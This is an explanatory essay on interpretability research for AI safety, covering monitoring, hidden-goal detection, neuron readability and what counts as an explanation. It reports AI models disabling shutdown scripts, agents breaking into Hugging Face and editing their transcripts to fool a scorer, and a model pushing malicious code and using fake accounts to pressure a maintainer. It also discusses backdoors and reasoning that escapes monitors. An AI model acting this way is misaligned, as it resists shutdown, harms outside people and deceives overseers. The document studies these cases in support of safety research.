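People have found and fixed many other problems without evidence from inside the model. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users and agreeing with them far too readily. Potts observes that people noticed this from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery, and mechanistic analysis did not reveal the problem in advance. Potts, an interpretability researcher, says a meaningful contribution from the field's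 methods would have convinced him of its value for safety, but in August 2025 he still had no such success to point to.

DeepMind researchers had a similar experience with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them all. The model could find and disable the script that would shut it down, and sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion, because it couldn't both finish the problems and obey the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. They had planned to examine the model's internals if necessary, but stopped because they already had an answer.

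The answer didn't hold for every model. Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers had no access to those models, so they could only guess at the reason.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is probably the closest thing since then to the success story Potts wanted. It came before release and changed what the developer could conclude from its tests. The large incidents of 2026 provide less support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the outside investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that neither their report nor OpenAI's contains the word "activation". The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, believing a scorer would read them, and the investigators found small alterations in roughly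 7% of those they evaluated. Internal evidence might have been valuable, but nobody could query the main model afterwards, so the case doesn't show whether the tools would have worked.

In a second incident, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

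*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This evidence, all drawn from what the model did and wrote, is enough to show that Mythos 5 couldn't be trusted with such a task. It doesn't settle whether the model had in some sense accepted its own excuse when it attacked, or was only producing a justification. Internal evidence might help to answer that.

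### Anthropic's shift towards monitoring

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, describes how Anthropic's team changed its own priorities. For most of its history, the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. In the year before the update, it moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of description.

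One reason to value partial understanding is that written reasoning may be getting less useful for monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful plans that a model writes down. If the model writes down only half of its harmful plans, the monitor catches 45% of the total. Any plan that affects what the model does next must still be present in its activations, so a monitor that inspects them could in principle catch the rest.

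Written reasoning is still useful. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the monitor wasn't running. Monitors that read activations don't always work on unfamiliar cases. Smith's linear probe worked almost perfectly on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. A company would therefore need to test an internal monitor on the kind of misbehaviour it was meant to catch, and examples are hard to collect when nothing in the text reveals the misbehaviour.

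The other main reason is the growing number of incidents. Lindsey says that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its situation drove the decision. He says his team has invested heavily in such investigations, including Anthropic's study of the AISI incident. Investigating an incident is a narrower task than explaining a whole model, because the investigators already know which action they want to explain.

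### What a clean result would prove

Partial methods work best when somebody already suspects a problem. Lindsey's team knew that Sonnet 4.5 might be recognising its tests, so they knew which direction to subtract. But a model could also have a fault that nobody has imagined, and finding such faults was part of the original case for reverse-engineering. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), hoped that reverse-engineering would help with "identifying new" safety problems and perhaps with anticipating problems in models that nobody had built yet.

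It is much harder to show that a fault is absent than to show that one is present. Nanda, whom Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little." How little depends on how often the method finds a fault that is there. Suppose a model has a hidden harmful goal with probability p. A scan detects such a goal with probability d and raises a false alarm on a harmless model with probability f. After a clean scan,

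probability of a hidden goal = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Let p be 10% and f be 5%.

| Chance of detecting a real goal | Probability of a goal after an alarm | Probability of a goal after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |

Even the weak scan is useful when it raises an alarm, because the probability triples and researchers know where to look. When it finds nothing, the probability hardly changes. A clean result from the stronger scan is quite reassuring, but only if people know that the scan detects 80% of real goals.

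Researchers can measure how often they detect goals they planted themselves, but it is less clear that this rate would apply to goals that arise by accident. In Anthropic's auditing game, most teams could see training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search through text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* praises the exercise but doubts that such a search would work on a real case.

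Methods can also look more complete than they are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what an autoencoder should find. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. If a dangerous feature were among those they missed, searching the features they had learned would not reveal it.

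Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises a more modest hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help us muddle through, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. This seems reasonable if the misses are random, because a method that overlooks a concept one time in ten would miss it in three independent checks only once in a thousand. But repeated checks would not find a concept that the method always misses, and training might favour such concepts if developers used the method to decide which models to keep.

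Behavioural methods have the same difficulty. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is good evidence about what the models did in those transcripts, but it can't rule out different behaviour in a situation that none of them contains.

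This is the strongest reason to keep trying for a fuller account. Someone who could explain every neuron would notice one that responds only to a password, even if the password never came up in testing. DeepMind's team suspects that models combine a readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail or put a limit on its effects. Ignoring it is fine for explaining why Gemini disabled a script, but showing that something is absent from a model requires the limit. Suppose the readable part always scores a safe answer at least 3 points above a harmful one, and the messy part can never change the difference by more than 2. The harmful answer could then never score higher, and nobody would have to explain the messy part in detail. But both statements have to hold for every possible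 input, which is far harder to establish than an average over ordinary text.

Critics of the pragmatic approach also worry that it will prevent anyone from reaching a fuller account. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete on practical tasks with methods that need fewer resources, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research sometimes produces the largest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they think most researchers in the field already prefer such work, so the next person to join would do more good on a practical problem. The team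 admits that it is hard to tell how crowded each kind of research is.

Amodei set a more ambitious target in 2025, writing that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the long run, he hoped for something like a brain scan with a high chance of revealing a model's tendency to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks, and many other problems. At the time, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make the known share about 3%.

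With 2027 less than a month away, researchers can test a suspicion about a particular model, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and sometimes trace the steps behind a particular answer. That is progress, but it falls well short of the target of detecting most problems. Researchers could show that a method meets that target only if they had an independent way to find the problems it missed, and the 2026 incidents came to light through transcripts and outside reports. Amodei also bet strongly that a reliable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years, which means by 2035 at the latest, but he worried at the time that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

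## Whether single neurons are readable units

Explaining a model more fully would be much easier if people could read its individual neurons. For several years most researchers in the field thought they mostly couldn't, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. In October 2026 an essay argued that they had given up on neurons too early. Researchers have now tested parts of this argument, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how to count.

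### How neurons got their reputation

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* begins with evidence he helped produce, much of it from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car signal among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. They could make sense of almost nothing in the last layer.

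Neurons in language models looked at least as hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used language models to explain the neurons of other language models. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

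The superposition hypothesis seemed to explain this. It also implied that a network could have grouped its features in many other ways about equally well. A researcher would then learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron, so there would be little point in studying the neuron.

### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues misread their main examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he says the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape found in both. He also says no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons in which the car was supposedly stored. If the network were storing the car there, something should retrieve it. He knows of no other published circuit of the kind superposition requires.

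He also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. With the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He concludes that the old design had made the late layers messy. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has a separate neuron for each kind. If lack of room caused superposition, the smallest networks should instead have had the most neurons that combine unrelated things.

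This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's neurons, because the two accounts predicted different things. It is weaker evidence about language models, which cover far more subjects. The "easy to interpret" ratings also came from someone who had come to expect readable neurons.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect something close to it as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

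A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so there is a risk of explaining too much. Training records help because they show the order in which a neuron acquired its responses. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the explanation would be wrong. It would also help to give raters a mix of real neurons and fake ones, made by combining the responses of two neurons at random, and ask them to tell the two kinds apart. If they found a plausible chain just as often for the fakes, the chains would mean very little.

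Cammarata's best-known figure comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Neurons have poles because many recent models compute a neuron's activation from two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

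activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The first sum, g · x, acts as a gate. If it is 4, SiLU gives about 3.9, so the activation is about 7.9 when u · x is 2 and about −7.9 when u · x is −2. The neuron can therefore push the stream in two opposite directions. Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations as separate poles. A neuron that responded to ships when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles, even though the neuron as a whole would respond to two unrelated topics.

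The 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and the researchers used different tools and standards. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says he kept the 90% figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

His employer, Goodfire, is an interpretability company that stands to gain if people believe him. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Because Goodfire has this stake, it matters more that some of the measurements come from other organisations.

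### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers can test whether neurons are useful units, without deciding what counts as one job, by counting how many a model needs for a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. They gave the model sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". The measure m was the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

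They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons. Each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of m with respect to that activation, and they kept the neurons with the highest results. They then took 40 new pairs and set all the other neurons to their average values:

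faithfulness = (m with only the circuit working − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

where m₀ is the value with every neuron set to its average. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 for m₀. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others working. If this gives 1.2, then the rest of the neurons account for only 0.05 of the effect, so the circuit has left out very little.

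About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. Circuits built from autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers used the output of the feed-forward layer, after the model had added the neurons' contributions together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the rest of the gap with a better way of estimating each neuron's importance.

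They also repeated the Dallas experiment in an open model. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Neurons are already part of the original model, so studying them directly leaves no reconstruction error, unlike using the replacement model that Anthropic's researchers built for Claude.

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, though. Two hundred neurons could determine whether a model writes "have" or "has" even if nobody could say what any of them did. Matching autoencoder features is also a fairly low standard, given how much those features miss.

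### Discarding the weak activations

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire tested readability more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This model also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

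To test how much the weak activations matter, they first kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The average loss rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would become 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability than before.

Tigges and colleagues next looked at what each neuron does when strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

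Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Using only a neuron's description, a language model acting as a judge could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. A vague description would often be enough to pass this test. If the description of the Colorado neuron were just "American places", it would still separate passages about Denver from most random text, even though it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on passages about Utah.

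The accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both for passages where the neuron fires and for passages where it doesn't. Out of 1,000 passages, the judge would pick out about 51, and the neuron would fire in only about one of them.

A second test is harder to pass with a vague description. The judge had to predict the neuron's activation on each token in text where it was highly active. When the researchers replaced the model's real activations with these predictions, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what activates the neurons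 most, though a neuron might also respond to things its description leaves out.

testingthewaters wants to know what texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The basic standard would be that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. This seems like the right test for safety work, given how DeepMind's autoencoder detectors fared on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

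### What a neuron adds

Researchers who studied the cat-and-car neuron looked at what made it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens from the workspace study to find which words each neuron's fixed output weights make the model more likely to say. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John" in both cases. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

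Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Earlier work had suggested instead that each layer might use its own code, in which case a neuron's label would be of little use in other layers.

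The 1% covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so the same neuron can still fire for unrelated reasons on different occasions, as the John neuron does. Using that neuron to detect talk of hacking tools would produce false alarms on discussions of the Bible. The lens can also give a misleading picture of a neuron. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions in the text corrupt the average used to compute the lens, and they have built a version that discards most of those positions.

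Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They or an AI agent picked neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. An advantage of using neurons is that nobody has to collect examples first.

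Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately given a fault, such as a backdoor, which a trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. This could help with the password problem. If further training had created a neuron that responds only to a password, its weights should have changed, and an auditor might notice the change without guessing the password. But the auditor would need a trustworthy earlier version of the model, and the method would be of little help with a fault already present in that version.

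They also examined public models trained to forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A behavioural test could easily miss this, because the model would get the questions wrong either way.

### Larger models need more neurons

The Goodfire test of weak activations used one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test allowed each model's loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. In the four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a greater number.

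| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. One could call the larger models cleaner because the share is lower, or harder to explain because they have more neurons.

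Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount. The allowance is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for one with a loss of 2, so the test is a little stricter for the better model. This probably doesn't account for a twentyfold rise.

Arora and colleagues needed 200 neurons because they only wanted to preserve the model's preference for one verb form over another, and they left the remaining neurons at their average values. inneratom-ai needed up to 286,000 because it tried to preserve nearly all of the model's ability to predict text, and it set the remaining neurons to zero. Explaining why a model wrote "have" can therefore require far fewer neurons than accounting for everything the model predicted at that point.

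The reply also questions whether Goodfire's model is as sparse as it looks. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. If we count it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, but it needs only 12% if the researchers rank all the neurons together.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a router sent only legal texts to one expert. A neuron there might appear to respond only to contracts, even if it would also respond to recipes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model Goodfire tested, whose routing depends less on what the token is.

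This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, since a model could use 286,000 neurons at once and every one could be readable. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% figure.

### How to count one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron in his essay responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to topics such as stories of other voyages and steam engines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fires on 100 tokens about the Titanic with strength 10, on 900 about other voyages with strength 2, and on 9,000 about old technology with strength 0.2.

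| Way of counting | Share of the neuron's activity about the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Only the 100 strongest activations | 100% |
| Every activation, weighted by the square of its strength | 72% |
| Every activation, weighted by its strength | 22% |
| Every activation equally | 1% |

A neuron that responds to the Titanic could represent the ship itself or the age of steam more broadly. When Cammarata considers only strong activations, the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, in fairly small samples. He somewhat opposes using one threshold for all neurons because he thinks researchers should respect the range each neuron has learned. Setting a separate threshold for each neuron may be sensible for studying a particular one, but it makes the overall percentage hard for others to reproduce.

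Tigges's experiment gives a reason to ignore weak activations, since the model predicts almost as well without them. The choice is less obvious for safety, because a weak response to some rare kind of text might be the first sign of a behaviour that nobody has tested for, and a threshold that suits ordinary text would discard it.

People also use different rules to decide whether two things are related. The cat-and-car neuron has a single function if we describe it by the shape that activates it, as does the John neuron if we describe it by the word it adds. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to come just before the word "boat". An automated tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. Each of these explanations is reasonable, but a researcher who accepts either a common cause or a common effect will count more neurons as readable than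 one who accepts only one of the two. A fair comparison with the 1.7% from 2023 would apply one rule, fixed beforehand, to both old and new models.

The essay's first critics mostly questioned how much it advances the understanding of language models, rather than whether single neurons are readable. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Potts called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical ways of explaining networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his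 claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

"Hunch" was a fairer description in October than it is now, because Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows published their measurements in November. Those measurements do little to answer Hilton, though. The 90% is the share of neuron poles to which people can assign a main function, while the 0.01% is presumably a rough judgement about how much of the model's computation anyone can explain. Both could be true, because someone could label most neuron poles without being able to explain much of the computation.

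### From readable parts to a readable whole

In the network that adds numbers by going round a circle, for example, someone could correctly label most neurons with a single frequency each and still not realise that the network was adding. To see that, they would need to know how the neurons' outputs combine and which trigonometric identity makes the combination useful.

Language models have far more combinations of neurons to check. A circuit of 200 neurons has 19,900 possible pairs, which a computer can check easily. The 286,000 neurons needed for a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model have about 41 billion. Most pairs probably don't matter on a given token, but researchers have to find out which ones do. Some of the neurons may also be unexplained. Cammarata found that nobody understands 2–4% of neurons in Qwen3-32B. If the same share held for the largest Gemma 3 model, roughly 6,000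 to 11,000 of those 286,000 neurons would be unexplained.

For facts, the combination of neurons matters more than any one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. Suppose 20 neurons each add 0.2 to the score of the right answer, which beats the next best answer by 2 points. Removing any one of them leaves the right answer 1.8 points ahead, and a researcher would have to remove 11 to change the result. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered. Readable labels make such a group easier to find, because the researcher can look for related labels, but they don't show how much each neuron contributes or what else raises or lowers the score.

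Neurons are also only part of a transformer, so a perfect description of the John neuron wouldn't explain how attention heads passed it information from the question about the Gospel.

The residual stream may need its own methods. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to compress features in the stream but not in the neurons. The stream is much more crowded. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers at each position, and each layer has 14,336 neurons that write to it. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but autoencoders wouldn't have been a mistake, because researchers would still need something like them to read the stream.

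Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, seems to expect something similar. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes the feed-forward layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need one kind of tool for the residual stream and another for attention.

Even with all the right tools, researchers would still have to decide which parts of a model belong together. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that nobody has a good enough definition of a circuit, and that the main source of confusion is questions that look like implementation details, such as where one circuit stops and another begins. A neuron at least has an obvious boundary, set by the model's design.

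Because the job is so large, Cammarata proposes having AI agents run very large numbers of experiments on neurons and circuits. Readable neurons would help, since an agent could study the model without first training an autoencoder. But someone would still have to check that the results together explain the model's behavior. Nanda's group did this for the addition network by replacing most of its neurons with simple formulas. The same test on a language model would replace most of its neurons at once with activations simulated from their written descriptions. The 73% that Tigges and colleagues report is for the damage from ablating a single neuron, and errors that are harmless when one neuron is simulated could be serious when thousands are simulated together.

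## What an explanation of a model must satisfy

Researchers have to decide what counts as explaining a model before they can check whether thousands of neuron descriptions explain it. Some have proposed philosophical conditions, and others prefer scores that a computer can calculate. A growing number also want proof that a method won't find things that aren't there.

### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a mechanistic explanation must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

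A model-level explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger system that runs it. "Dallas makes the model represent Texas, which makes it favour Austin" meets this condition. If a chatbot names the wrong capital because the program happened to draw an unlikely token, an explanation that cites the draw may be correct, but it fails this condition because the random draw happens outside the network.

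An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" fails, since there is no aether. For language models, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and changing the activations can make the model mistake the property. The Texas features from the Dallas example seem to pass, because swapping them changed the model's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation based on the "efficiency" of a network's circuits fails, because efficiency is a hypothesised measure. This may be too strict, since the pressure of a gas is real and can burst a tyre, even though no single molecule has a pressure.

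A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" is true but fails this standard, because it only cites a law. "Heat made the atoms vibrate more, which pushed them further apart" meets it, and so does the account of the network that adds by going round a circle. A probe that can tell true statements from false ones fails, because it finds only a correlation.

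A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong, which is part of what separates a theory from a metaphor. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a falsifiable explanation of the seasons because it implies that Australia and Greece have opposite seasons, whereas the moods of Zeus could account for any pattern of seasons.

These conditions exclude general laws of learning, a model's written reasoning and most talk of its beliefs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that excluded work can be useful, and mainly want people to be clear about what "mechanistic" means.

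They also want an explanation to match the model at every stage, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Any activations it implies at each layer should be close to the model's own. An explanation that mentioned only the direct link from Dallas to Austin would give the right answer but leave out the Texas step in the middle layers.

### The computational trace

A computational trace, which records every multiplication and addition a model performs on one prompt, meets all four conditions. It describes only the network, refers to weights and activations that exist, leaves no gaps, and would be refuted by a single wrong sum. It also matches the model perfectly at every layer and amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output.

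A trace of a model's arithmetic doesn't help anyone understand the model. For Llama-3-8B, the trace would contain about eight billion multiplications per token, and someone who read them all would understand no more than a person who works through Karpathy's tiny model by hand.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this problem and conclude that the trace is a valid explanation but not a good one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists more than a dozen explanatory virtues for telling good explanations from bad ones. These virtues are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and the trace has only some of them.

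| Virtue | Meaning | Does the trace have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It fits the data already collected | Yes |
| Precision | It rules out most other outcomes | Yes |
| Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself | Yes |
| Unification | It explains many observations together | No, it starts afresh for each input |
| Simplicity | It is short, or has few parts | No |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts new observations | No |
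| Being hard to vary | Small changes would make it worse | No |
| Lawfulness | It draws on general principles | No |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important, and the trace lacks all three.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed the idea that explanations should be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits Hades each year. This is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, but a storyteller could swap in other gods and make the same predictions. Nobody can change the tilt of the Earth's axis in the modern explanation without changing what it predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

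log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that E gives to the data. Suppose an explanation takes 40 bits to write down and gives the data a probability of 2^−100. Using logarithms to base 2, its score is −140. Adding an exception might cost 15 bits and raise the probability to 2^−95, for a score of −150. Removing a step might save 10 bits but lower the probability to 2^−160, for a score of −190. If every other small change also makes the score worse, the explanation is hard to vary. The trace isn't, because someone could round off many of its weights, saving a lot of bits and losing almost no accuracy.

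The virtues therefore exclude the trace for sensible reasons. They are less helpful for choosing between two serious explanations, partly because there is no agreed measure of simplicity. Suppose we can explain how Llama 3.1 8B does a task using either 200 neurons or 50 autoencoder features. If we count parts, the features are simpler. If we count bits, identifying one of the model's 459,000 neurons takes about 19 bits, so all 200 take about 3,800. Each feature is a direction made up of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the 50 features take over three million bits, which makes the neurons simpler. But if everyone already has the autoencoder's dictionary of 131,072 features, identifying one takes 17 bits, and the features are simpler again at 850 bits in total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to define simplicity is an open question, and that researchers with different purposes can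 reasonably weigh the virtues differently.

### Explanatory optimism

Preferring simple explanations helps only if a simple enough explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "principle of explanatory optimism" for the hope that one exists. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may use notes, tools and as much time as they need, but the explanation should be relatively short. As models get bigger, its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights.

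The principle would be false if models relied heavily on alien concepts, which affect what a model does but which nobody could translate into terms a person understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if even the weak form were false, researchers should consider working on something else. They don't argue that the weak form is true, and leave that to future work.

The principle isn't falsifiable until somebody defines the complexity class, because a defender could say that any incomprehensible model falls outside it. Failing to find an explanation doesn't refute the principle either, since researchers may not have looked hard enough. This is a weakness in a principle meant to support a field of falsifiable explanations.

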